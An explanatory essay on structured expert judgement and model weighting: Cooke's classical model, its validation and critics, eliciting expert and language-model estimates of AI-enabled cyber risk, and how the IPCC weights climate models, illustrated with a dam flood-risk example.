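*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how to calculate the scores. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the true value has a 5% chance of being below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. A hydrologist estimating next January's peak flow at a gauge above the dam might answer 40, 90 and 200 cubic metres a second. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If the hydrologist judges uncertainty well, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest.

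The *calibration score* measures how far the hits depart from that pattern. If *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) are the expected shares and *s* are the observed shares, the relative entropy *I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ) is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. With *M* seed questions, the analyst computes 2*M* × *I* and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

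Suppose two invented hydrologists, Marta and Jonas, answer ten seed questions each.

| Interval | Expected hits | Marta's hits | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) | Jonas's hits | *s* ln(*s*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.069 | 4 | 0.832 |
| 5% value to median | 4.5 | 4 | −0.047 | 1 | −0.150 |
| Median to 95% value | 4.5 | 4 | −0.047 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
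| Relative entropy *I* | | | 0.044 | | 1.057 |
| 20 × *I* | | | 0.89 | | 21.1 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.83 | | 0.0001 |

Marta's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect 1 would require half a hit. Reaching 1 takes at least twenty questions. Jonas is badly overconfident, because seven of the ten true values fell outside ranges that he gave a 90% chance of containing them.

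An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the *information score* is higher for narrow ones. It is also a relative entropy, Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ), where *r*ₖ is the share of the whole scale that interval *k* takes up. The scale covers all the experts' values and the true value, plus a further 10% at each end. On the 0 to 100 scale used for percentages, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. The analyst averages the score over all the seed questions.

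An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Suppose Marta's information score is 0.5 and Jonas's is 2 because his ranges are much narrower. The products are about 0.41 and 0.0002, so Jonas gets roughly one two-thousandth of Marta's weight. Cooke intended this. Calibration scores within a panel often differ by factors of thousands, while information scores among 322 experts in older studies ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81, so experts rarely gain weight by giving ranges that are too narrow.

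Finally, the analyst gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores fall below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score in turn and combines the remaining experts in a linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average of their probability distributions. The analyst scores each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of the two scores.

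Weighting experts by their scores often leaves very few with any weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, and in 12 of them the weighted result had the same scores as the panel's best expert alone. Hanea and Nane reply that experts with zero weight still help to set the scale, and that they usually know much the same things as those who keep their weight. That may be so, but a town that convened ten hydrologists might not realize that it had adopted the opinion of one.

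### Choosing the seed questions

This scoring method depends on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real question. Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by how closely they resemble the real question and by whether the answer already exists. The last column applies this classification to the dam.

| Type of seed | How desirable | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
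| Prediction in the same subject | Most | Next winter's peak flow on this river |
| Past value in the same subject | Reasonably | A peak flow from this river's unpublished records |
| Prediction in a neighbouring subject | Reasonably | Next winter's peak flow on a similar river elsewhere |
| Past value in a neighbouring subject | Last resort | An unpublished peak flow from that other river |

Sometimes data exist only for neighbouring subjects. When a parasite was found in an oyster species it had not been known to infect, organisers asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the newly infected species. Hanea and Nane admit that nobody yet knows how well experts apply their knowledge of one subject to a neighbouring one.

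Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, which takes a workshop of a day or more. The questions should require judgement, not just memory, and have the same format as the real question, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. A reviewer should ask to see all of them, since organisers who choose the seed questions can influence how much weight each expert gets.

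### Scoring a model instead of a person

The classical model scores people, but the town has to weight flood models. It could score hydrologists and weight their answers by those scores, or score models A, B and C directly.

Scoring experts requires a question about a measurable quantity. "Which model is right?" doesn't qualify, because nobody can measure how much weight a model deserves. Cooke and colleagues advise describing an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. For example, the organisers could ask in how many of the next 100,000 years the dam would overflow if the climate and the gate rules stayed as they are. Each hydrologist would answer using whichever flood models they trust.

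The same arithmetic can score models directly, since a flood model that carries its uncertainties forward also produces 5%, 50% and 95% values. A model can also be run on hundreds of seed questions, which would tire an expert. But old floods make poor seed questions for a model whose developers tuned it to old floods, so the organisers need records that the developers never saw, or they have to wait for new ones.

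A person like Marta can widen her range when she sees that a question lies outside her experience, but a flood model's range reflects only the uncertainties that its developers put in, and it can stay narrow where the equations no longer hold. If the code that A and B share happens to work well in ordinary winters, the scoring will also give both weight for it.

Suppose the town scores the three models on ordinary winter flows and gets performance weights of 0.60 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.05 for C. The weighted average yearly risk of overflow is 0.60 × 0.0002 + 0.35 × 0.0008 + 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00065. This is under the limit, so the AI controller passes, whereas it failed with equal weights.

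If the ratio of A's weight to B's stays the same, the controller would fail once C's weight reached about 13%. The decision therefore depends on whether C's weight should be 5% or 13%, and the test included only winters in which no storm stalled over the hills. The test might have lowered C's weight because C's developers concentrated on the rare storms that could overflow the dam.

### The record of performance weights

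Experts need testing because many of them are poorly calibrated. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate. Of the 322 experts in older studies, 73% had calibration scores below 0.05. Combining experts' judgments helps a great deal, even when all experts are weighted equally. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combined distributions from 74 studies. A third of these distributions used equal weights, and only 6.7% of all 222 scored below 0.05.

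In 2008 Cooke and Louis Goossens published the data from the first 45 commissioned studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights. But they had scored both methods on the same seed questions that set the weights. This *in-sample* comparison favours performance weights, because they give more weight to experts who did well on those questions.

The true values of the quantities of interest rarely become known, so a fairer test has to reuse the seeds. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of each study's seeds and scored the result on the other 20%. With ten seeds there are 45 ways to hold back two, and they averaged the scores over all of them. They used the 33 newer studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds.

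On the same seeds used to set the weights, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and the product of calibration and information was typically 3.4 times as high. On the held-back seeds, they scored higher in 26 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good, and the typical ratio fell to 1.4. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seeds. Performance weights scored higher in 42 of those studies, with a typical ratio of about 1.6.

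The gain comes entirely from narrower ranges. In the 33 studies, performance weights gave about twice as much information on held-back seeds as equal weights did, but only about three quarters of the calibration score. In the larger set, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so the loss is modest. But a handful of held-back seeds is a weak test for overconfidence, and a safety limit depends on the extremes, where too narrow a range is most harmful.

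Cooke and colleagues also report that performance weights improve single best guesses by 65% compared with the simplest method, which is to average the experts' medians. The size of the improvement depends on this choice of baseline. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but averaging their whole distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200.

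Over 570 such predictions, performance weights cut the baseline's typical error by about 39%, and equally weighted distributions cut it by about 32%. So most of the improvement comes from asking experts for ranges and combining the ranges properly. Scoring the experts adds much less, and this comparison appears to be in-sample. A team led by Justin Eggstaff tested best guesses on held-back seeds from 62 mostly older studies, and the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one 74% of the time.

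The differences between experts could still be noise, if some were tired or got unlucky questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers to each question among imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. If the differences were noise, only two or three of the real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did.

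That is very strong evidence that some people are better at this than others, at least across the seeds of one session. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels. Shuffling can't show whether the skill carries over to the real question, because it uses only the seeds. Scoring also helps mainly when the panel includes a good expert. Performance weights typically doubled the combined score on held-back seeds where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and raised it by about a fifth elsewhere.

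### What the critics say

In 2008, Robert Clemen first asked how the method performs on questions that had not been used to set the weights. He left out one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the result on the missing seed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same technique to 28 studies and found a clear advantage, but it disappeared when they extended the sample to 40. Colson and Cooke note large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and the ones Cooke had published.

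Cooke's main reply is that leaving out one seed at a time is biased. For example, two experts might predict coin tosses, with one giving heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails they deserve equal weight, and their combined probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of heads rises to 0.68. The test then scores that forecast on the missing tail, to which it gives only 0.32. Leaving out a head does the reverse, so in both cases the weights shift towards the expert who did worse on the missing toss.

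The reply explains why this test might miss a real advantage. But Clemen was right to ask, because the advantage shrank from 3.4 to 1.4 when Colson and Cooke measured it on seed questions they had held back.

Critics also object that the calibration score isn't a *proper scoring rule*, which would give experts their best expected score when they report what they really believe. Colson and Cooke answer that the combined score, with its cut-off, has this property in the long run, but ten questions are too few to count as a long run.

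In 2015 Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated. They estimated that detecting a difference in calibration of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements, as reported in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). Weighting experts equally avoids the problem because the weights don't have to be estimated.

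Defenders of the method can reply that it doesn't need to detect such small differences. In the 33 newer studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's, and ten questions are plenty to tell Marta from Jonas. Hanea and Nane warn against treating small differences in score as meaningful. In one of their examples, two experts give identical ranges and differ only in four medians. One scores 0.83 and the other 0.39, but Hanea and Nane regard both as well calibrated.

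But the formula would give the first of those experts about twice the weight of the second. The scores work well for identifying people who should get little or no weight, but much less well for deciding whether someone should get 5% or 13%. Colson and Cooke sensibly suggest that organisers may prefer equal weights for a panel if performance weights do better than equal weights on the full set of seeds but worse on held-back ones.

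Discussion may work as well as scoring. Williams and colleagues compared three ways of combining experts' answers in an exercise to help plan a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. The three were equal weights, the classical model and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts discuss their answers and agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. All three did better than individual experts, and SHELF did best. This is only one exercise, but it is useful because it comes from outside Cooke's circle, and Cooke co-wrote both of the large validation studies.

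### When the seeds all miss together

The chi-squared test assumes that the seed questions are independent. If all ten seed questions for the dam are about peak flows on nearby rivers in the same winter, one unusually wet month could push every answer above the experts' medians, and a well-calibrated hydrologist would then get a very low calibration score.

Calleo (October 2026) measured the problem and proposed a correction in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. About 5% of perfectly calibrated experts should score below 0.05, but in his simulations with strongly related seeds, 14% did with ten seeds and 68% did with a hundred. Adding related seeds makes the test look more powerful but provides little new information. If every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them provides more information than about 15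 independent seeds.

The simplest version of the correction replaces the number of seeds in the formula with the *effective* number. If the ten seeds at the dam count as only five, 20 × *I* becomes 10 × *I*. Jonas's calibration score rises from 0.0001 to about 0.014, and Marta's from 0.83 to 0.93. Jonas still does badly, but Marta's lead shrinks from a factor of about 8,000 to about 65.

Calleo applied the idea to 45 published studies with 453 experts. He didn't know how closely related most of the seeds were, so he tried several assumptions. If the seeds were equivalent to half as many independent ones, the share of experts scoring below 0.05 would fall from 75% to 53%, and more than 5% of the total weight would move in 44% of the studies. For three studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil, he could estimate how closely related the seeds were from the regions, periods and quantities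 they covered. These studies had 18 to 21 seeds, equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones. Those estimates and some of the conclusions about individual experts depend a good deal on modelling choices.

A single set of true values also can't fully separate a shared surprise from a shared mistake. If every flow is above Marta's median, the winter may have been unusual or she may underestimate floods. In Calleo's simulations, the corrected weights forecast about as well as the old ones or slightly worse. The correction is useful because it shows how much evidence the scores contain. Anyone who reviews a study should ask for the effective number of seeds as well as the actual number.

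### Asking experts about AI

Organisers have begun to elicit probabilities for risks from AI, but mostly by discussion. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and revise them in private, and then the organisers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level should reduce overconfidence. Organisers can add seed questions, but the protocol doesn't require them. Murray and colleagues use calibration exercises to train their experts.

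The same group, from the organisation SaferAI, applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage. Experts then say how those figures would change if attackers had an AI system of a given ability, defined by the hardest task the system can solve in a published test of hacking skill.

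Each expert had to give 50 estimates for a single model of a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies, with a range and a written reason for each, and then take part in a second round. Human experts completed only this model. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the chance that a step would succeed, and they disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable. In seven of the nine attack models, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

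It is unclear who counts as an expert on such questions. Few people know both AI and a particular kind of harm well. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists who had a track record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine agreed. People who can spare weeks for such a study may differ from those who can't.

Reputation is not a reliable way to choose among experts. Cooke tried weighting them by how often the rest of the panel had cited their papers, and the classical model did better. In a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, the winning team, Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, used results to pick a small group of "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 ordinary volunteers. This effectively gave about 98% of the participants no weight. But the tournament covered current events, and some of its questions would have resolved within months.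 SaferAI brought in superforecasters to run the discussion and question the experts' reasoning, which seems a good use of them.

### Language models as experts

Because human experts are scarce, SaferAI also asked a language model for estimates, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. SaferAI gave the model descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists, such as a leader of teams that test companies' systems by attacking them. The model answered once in each role, and SaferAI took a simple average of the answers. One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible ones.

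The simulated experts' estimates of the chance that a step would succeed were close to the human experts' estimates. When estimating quantities, the simulated experts usually predicted a smaller effect from AI, and their estimate of the total risk was lower. The gap widened as the tasks got harder. The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty than the humans, especially about more capable AI.

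SaferAI checked the method in several ways. Given a description of a hacking task, the language model could roughly predict how long the fastest human team had taken to solve it. Its risk estimates rose with the ability of the hypothetical AI and changed sensibly when the attackers or the defences improved. The estimates also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts.

The solve times are almost seed questions, but they came from a published test, so the language model may have seen them in training. Agreement with humans is also weak evidence of accuracy when nobody has scored the humans. Five roles played by one language model share its blind spots, much as A and B share code, so a narrow spread of answers is less reassuring than it would be from five independent experts.

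Language models could, however, meet Bolger and Rowe's demand for 1,546 judgements in an afternoon. Organisers would need to use questions whose answers did not exist when training ended, and repeat the test for each new version. Newer models are far more capable than the one SaferAI used, but they still need their own scores. If the estimates support a guarantee for an AI system, the organisers should also avoid relying on a language model from the company that built the system.

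### Seeds for harms that have never happened

Asking experts for last year's number of AI-caused catastrophes would reveal little. The oyster study suggests asking about related quantities instead. SaferAI's approach of splitting an attack into steps helps, because organisers can measure some steps even if the whole attack has never occurred. Here are some candidate questions for a cyber-risk panel.

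| Possible seed question | When the answer arrives | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| How many ransomware attacks will a national agency report next quarter? | Within months | What attackers could do with much stronger AI |
| What will the next major AI system score on a given hacking test? | On release | Whether skill in a test leads to real damage |
| In an unpublished trial, how much better did novices do with AI help? | On publication | How determined attackers behave |
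| In how many of a company's confidential security exercises did the attackers get in? | Organisers already know | Targets that are less well prepared |

A panel could answer 15 or 20 of these in a day. The results would identify people who are wildly overconfident about cybersecurity and AI, and Cooke's data suggest there would be many. It would be reasonable to give those people little weight on the harder questions too.

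It would be less reasonable to use the scores for fine distinctions between experts, because many of the seed questions would depend on the speed of AI progress. If AI improves faster than everyone expected, attack counts, test scores and trial results could all be higher than predicted, and twenty seeds might provide only as much information as a few independent ones. The panel's best scorer might just be the person who was most optimistic about AI progress that year. Organisers can reduce the problem by including seeds that depend little on AI progress, such as how quickly companies install security updates, and by spreading the rest over several years.

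Scoring experts on extreme risks is even harder, because an expert may be excellent at predicting next quarter's ransomware attacks and have no special insight into an attack that happens once in a thousand years. The closest thing to a suitable seed question is one about a rare event in a neighbouring field, such as the worst loss in an insurer's unpublished records. For the dam, the questions could be about storms that stalled over other valleys. Model C might do much better on those than it did on ordinary winters, and giving it only about 13% of the weight would change the verdict.

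## Weighting climate models: what the IPCC does

Scientists have dozens of rival climate models, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has to turn their results into ranges that governments can use. The IPCC is a United Nations body with 195 member countries. Volunteer scientists assess the published literature for it, and it does no research of its own. Their most recent assessment is the Sixth Assessment Report, whose volume on physical climate science came out in 2021.

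Climate models are large programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. Modelling centres run them through the same experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The IPCC used results from the project's third phase, CMIP3, in its 2007 assessment, from CMIP5 in 2013 and from CMIP6 in 2021. Each experiment about the future assumes a *scenario*, a path for emissions. Within one scenario, the models' results differ because they represent the climate differently and because the climate varies naturally from decade to decade.

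### One model, one vote

For many years IPCC authors mostly averaged the models' results and used their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Climate scientists call this *model democracy*, because every model gets one vote. Knutti (2010) explains what is wrong with it in *The end of model democracy?*. He credits the phrase to Vladimir Kattsov, a Russian climate scientist who used it at an IPCC meeting in 2006.

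Knutti imagines a host deciding whether to put up a tent for tomorrow's garden party. The host reads a newspaper forecast, asks the farmer next door and looks at the sky. A second newspaper would add little, because all the papers take their forecasts from a few weather models. The 25 or so models in CMIP3 had the same problem, and some studies suggested that they behaved like only five to ten independent ones.

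Nobody had designed the collection of models. Any centre could contribute, and most sent only their best model, calibrated to the same observations as everyone else's. No centre was trying to produce extreme results. Where nobody can measure a quantity directly, modellers may also feel safer with a value close to those of other models. The true uncertainty could therefore be larger than the spread of the models' results.

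Knutti was much less sure what should replace equal weights. Modellers can't check a projection for 2100 in time for the result to be useful, and he found that in most cases how well a model simulated today's climate had little or no relation to the change it projected. Giving unusual models less weight would also favour similar models, even if they were similar because they shared a mistake. He thought it would be less controversial to start by dropping a few very poor models, such as any that fail to conserve mass.

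### Models from the same family

As with flood models A and B, agreement between climate models is weaker evidence when the models share code. Pirtle et al. (2010) complained that climate modellers often took agreement as a sign of a robust result without checking whether the models were independent.

Researchers can look for shared origins among climate models by comparing their output. In *Climate model genealogy*, Masson and Knutti (2011) grouped models by how their simulated temperature or rainfall varied over space and time. Models from the same institution ended up close together, as did models that used versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model.

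The other method is to trace the code, which Kuma et al. (2023) did in *Climate Model Code Genealogy*, identifying 12 main families. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a research centre in Canada, the study covered 167 models, and the three largest families made up about 70% of CMIP6, compared with 52% of CMIP5. Weighting the CMIP6 models by ancestry lowers their average *climate sensitivity* (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) by about 0.25°C, but the same weighting makes almost no difference in CMIP5.

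Models in the same family don't always behave alike. The six CMIP6 models descended from a model of Britain's Hadley Centre behave very similarly and have high climate sensitivities. But the two largest families, with 17 and 14 models, are spread widely around the overall average, partly because each centre tunes the shared code differently. Shared code is a good reason to suspect that two models will make the same mistake, but someone still has to check whether they do.

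The effect of grouping related models also depends on what is being projected. In a test the IPCC describes, researchers treated CMIP5 models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as a single model. This changed the average and range of projected global warming by much less than 0.1°C, but it substantially changed agreement about El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, add that some kinds of similarity are welcome. All climate models should use the same equations for the motion of fluids, because the evidence for those equations is overwhelming. Independence matters where observations leave room for different choices. At the dam, A and B can both conserve water without harm, but their shared assumption that storms never stall over the hills is a problem because the records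 can't settle whether it is true.

Abramowitz and colleagues recommend, as a general-purpose rule, using one model from each institution. They also recommend removing near-copies that different institutions submitted, and keeping a second model from the same institution if it takes a genuinely different approach. They warn that the rule may stop working as institutions copy and co-develop more of their code.

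### A formula for fit and similarity

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed a formula that gives a model more weight if it fits observations well and less if it resembles other models. Before rescaling, the weight of model *i* is

*w*ᵢ = exp(−(*D*ᵢ/*a*)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/*b*)²)),

where the sum covers every other model *j*. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Knutti and colleagues write the constants *a* and *b* as sigmas with the subscripts *D* and *S*.

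| Term | Meaning | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| *D*ᵢ | Distance between model *i*'s results and observations | How far A's simulated winter flows are from the gauge records |
| *S*ᵢⱼ | Distance between the results of models *i* and *j* | How far A's simulated flows are from B's |
| *a* | How quickly weight falls as the fit gets worse | The analyst chooses it |
| *b* | How close two models must be to count as similar | The analyst chooses it |

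The top of the fraction equals 1 for a perfect fit. It drops to a little over a third when the model's distance from observations is *a*, and to about 2% at twice that distance. The bottom is roughly the number of times the model appears in the collection. It is close to 1 for a model with no near neighbours and 2 for a model with one exact copy. Two identical models each get half the weight that one would get alone, so nobody can gain influence by submitting the same model twice.

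Suppose A, B and C fit the gauge records equally well, and A and B simulate nearly the same flows. The bottom of the fraction is then 2 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, so the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The average risk is 0.25 × 0.0002 + 0.25 × 0.0008 + 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.00275 a year. This is nearly three times the permitted risk, so the AI controller fails. With equal weights, the average was 0.002.

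Knutti and colleagues tested the formula on Arctic sea ice in September, when the ice covers its smallest area. Weighting the models equally is hard to defend there, because some simulated almost no September ice in the present day and others simulated more in 2100 than exists now. The team measured fit by the average extent of the ice, its trend, monthly temperatures and their year-to-year variation. In a scenario with moderate emissions, the weighted models gave a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres of ice by 2100, while the unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion.

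They admit that there is no objective way to set *a* and *b*. To choose *a*, they ran a *perfect-model test*, which treats each model in turn as the real world. The test uses that model's simulated past to weight the others, then checks whether the weighted range contains its simulated future. A 90% range should contain that future about 90% of the time, which required *a* to be at least 0.37. With only one model from each institution, the minimum rose to 0.57. They used 0.37 because they thought 0.57 might be too cautious. They set *b* to 0.5, a choice that made little difference.

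In the dam example, that choice could decide the verdict. Suppose A and B are still near-copies, each at distance 0.3 from the gauge records, and C is at distance 0.7.

| Value of *a* | C's weight | Average yearly risk | Limit of 0.001 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 5% | 0.00073 | met |
| 0.57 | 23% | 0.0015 | not met |

Neither number has special meaning for floods, but the example shows how much the analyst's choice of value can change the result. Reviewers of such weights should ask for results across a range of values. Knutti and colleagues themselves want analysts to publish unweighted results alongside weighted ones, justify their measures of fit on physical grounds, and repeat the calculation with other measures and data. If the results keep changing, the weighting is probably too strong.

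The perfect-model test is also worth running on the dam models. When C is treated as the real world, the true risk is 0.005, but any weighted average of A and B lies between 0.0002 and 0.0008. No choice of *a* or *b* can raise the average to 0.005, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the models. The town would learn that it has too few models to weight safely. A good result would be weaker evidence, because a mistake shared by all the models would also be in each pretend world.

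Other tests have had mixed results. Abramowitz and colleagues describe experiments in which Nadja Herger and her team chose subsets of models by their fit to past temperatures. Subsets chosen for average temperature also did well on the pretend worlds' future, but subsets chosen for the temperature trend did not. Choosing models by performance alone, ignoring how much they depend on each other, sometimes gave a worse average than choosing at random. *How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, describes later work by the same group in which tuning a collection of models to one variable made estimates of others worse and the uncertainty ranges too narrow.

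### How the IPCC states a range

The IPCC did not adopt the 2017 formula as a general rule. Its Fifth Assessment had selected models of Arctic sea ice by their fit to observations, and later work showed that natural variability had distorted the comparison. The Sixth Assessment concluded that there was no universal, robust method of weighting models and that the process had to include expert judgement.

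By default, the IPCC takes the range that covers the middle 90% of the models, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and treats it as having only about a 66% chance of containing the truth. The lower figure allows for errors the models share and processes they leave out. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this makes the curve about 1.7 times as wide. Nobody derived that factor from data, but using it is more honest than treating the models' spread as the whole uncertainty.

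The word the IPCC uses for such a range is *likely*, which has a fixed meaning in its reports.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A second scale, from very low to very high *confidence*, describes how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. The two scales measure different things. Someone can have high confidence in a 50% chance of heads for a coin they know is fair, but very low confidence in the same forecast for a coin they have never seen. The IPCC puts the very likely range of climate sensitivity at 2°C to 5°C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper end.

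### The hot models

CMIP6 made the default hard to defend for temperature, because many of the new models warmed much more than the old ones. Canada's CanESM5 has a climate sensitivity of 5.64°C and Japan's MIROC6 has one of 2.60°C, according to *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation*. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that 18% of the CMIP6 models had sensitivities above 5°C. About 27% were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model.

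Many of the hot models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also had trouble. This was evidence against their high sensitivities. A large 2020 review led by Steven Sherwood combined evidence from physical processes, historical warming and the distant past, and concluded that the range of sensitivities should be narrower. The IPCC's own range left roughly a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 5°C, so models above that value were more than three times as common in CMIP6 as the range implied.

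The IPCC attributes about half of the increase in projected warming since CMIP5 to higher climate sensitivity, and the other half to stronger heating from greenhouse gases and other influences in scenarios that were supposed to be comparable.

The Sixth Assessment dealt with the problem by producing *assessed warming*, which combines the models with other evidence. It first averaged the ranges from three published methods that use observed temperatures to narrow the models' range. Separately, it used an *emulator*, a very simple climate model set to match the assessed sensitivity. It then averaged the emulator's range with the one from the three methods (IPCC, *Figure 4.11*).

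The emulator needs only two main numbers, which are the extra heat the planet sends back to space and the heat the oceans take up, both per degree of warming. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre. If the planet eventually warms by 3°C, it must send back 4/3, or 1.33, watts per degree. If it has warmed by 1.8°C when a steady rise in carbon dioxide reaches doubling, outgoing heat and ocean uptake must together equal 4/1.8, or 2.22, watts per degree, which leaves 0.89 for the oceans.

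The results for 2081–2100, in degrees Celsius above the average for 1850–1900, were as follows.

| Emissions | CMIP6 average, with the middle 90% of models | Assessed best estimate, with the very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| Intermediate | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
| Very high | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

Under the default rule, the intermediate range of 2.1–4.0°C would have counted as *likely*. The assessed range of 2.1–3.5°C is narrower, yet the IPCC calls it *very likely*. This large gain in certainty came from evidence outside the models. That evidence is strong, but the two halves of the calculation are not independent, because the record of past warming both narrowed the models' range and helped set the emulator's sensitivity. The IPCC also used equal weighting when it combined methods, giving the three methods the same weight and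 then giving the emulator as much weight as all three together.

The assessed figures are global averages, which are little use to someone planning for local floods. Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged researchers to stop averaging all the CMIP6 models equally. In their article for Carbon Brief, they suggest a quick screen based on the *transient climate response*, the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled. Keeping only models with a response between 1.4°C and 2.2°C closely reproduces the assessed warming and discards 40% of the models. A similar screen on climate sensitivity discards 60%.

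Screening can discard models that run too hot but simulate other things well. A model's projection of future drought in the American Southwest, for instance, has little to do with its sensitivity. Hausfather and colleagues therefore suggest an approach the IPCC also uses, which is to look at what each model projects at 2°C of warming, whatever year the model reaches it, and use separate evidence to estimate when the world will reach it. They also want to keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes.

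The town could treat model C the same way. Suppose C's yearly risk of 0.005 comes from a 2% chance of a stalled storm and a 25% chance that such a storm would overflow the dam. If weather records from similar valleys suggest that storms stall only half as often, the risk falls to 0.0025, and the controller would still fail. The hydrologists can then use C's description of what a stalled storm does without accepting its estimate of how often one occurs.

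Practice outside the IPCC has varied since the Sixth Assessment. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* describes methods ranging from very rigorous ones to simply throwing models out. *High-resolution (1 km) Köppen-Geiger maps for 1901–2099 based on constrained CMIP6 projections*, which maps climate zones, excluded models based on their past warming trend and both measures of sensitivity.

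### Ice sheets and outcomes outside the range

Sometimes none of the models can represent an important process well. For example, rising seas could undermine Antarctica's ice sheets, and tall ice cliffs could collapse under their own weight, but scientists disagree about how fast this could happen. In 2019 a team led by Jonathan Bamber scored 22 specialists by Cooke's method and published their combined estimates. The median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C by then, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres.

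The Sixth Assessment used these estimates, together with a model of collapsing ice cliffs, but kept both out of its main range. For very high emissions, that range is a sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. A separate dashed curve, labelled "low confidence", reaches 1.7 metres. The report treats this as a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome. For such outcomes it uses *storylines*, physically consistent accounts of how events could unfold, which readers can consider without an agreed probability.

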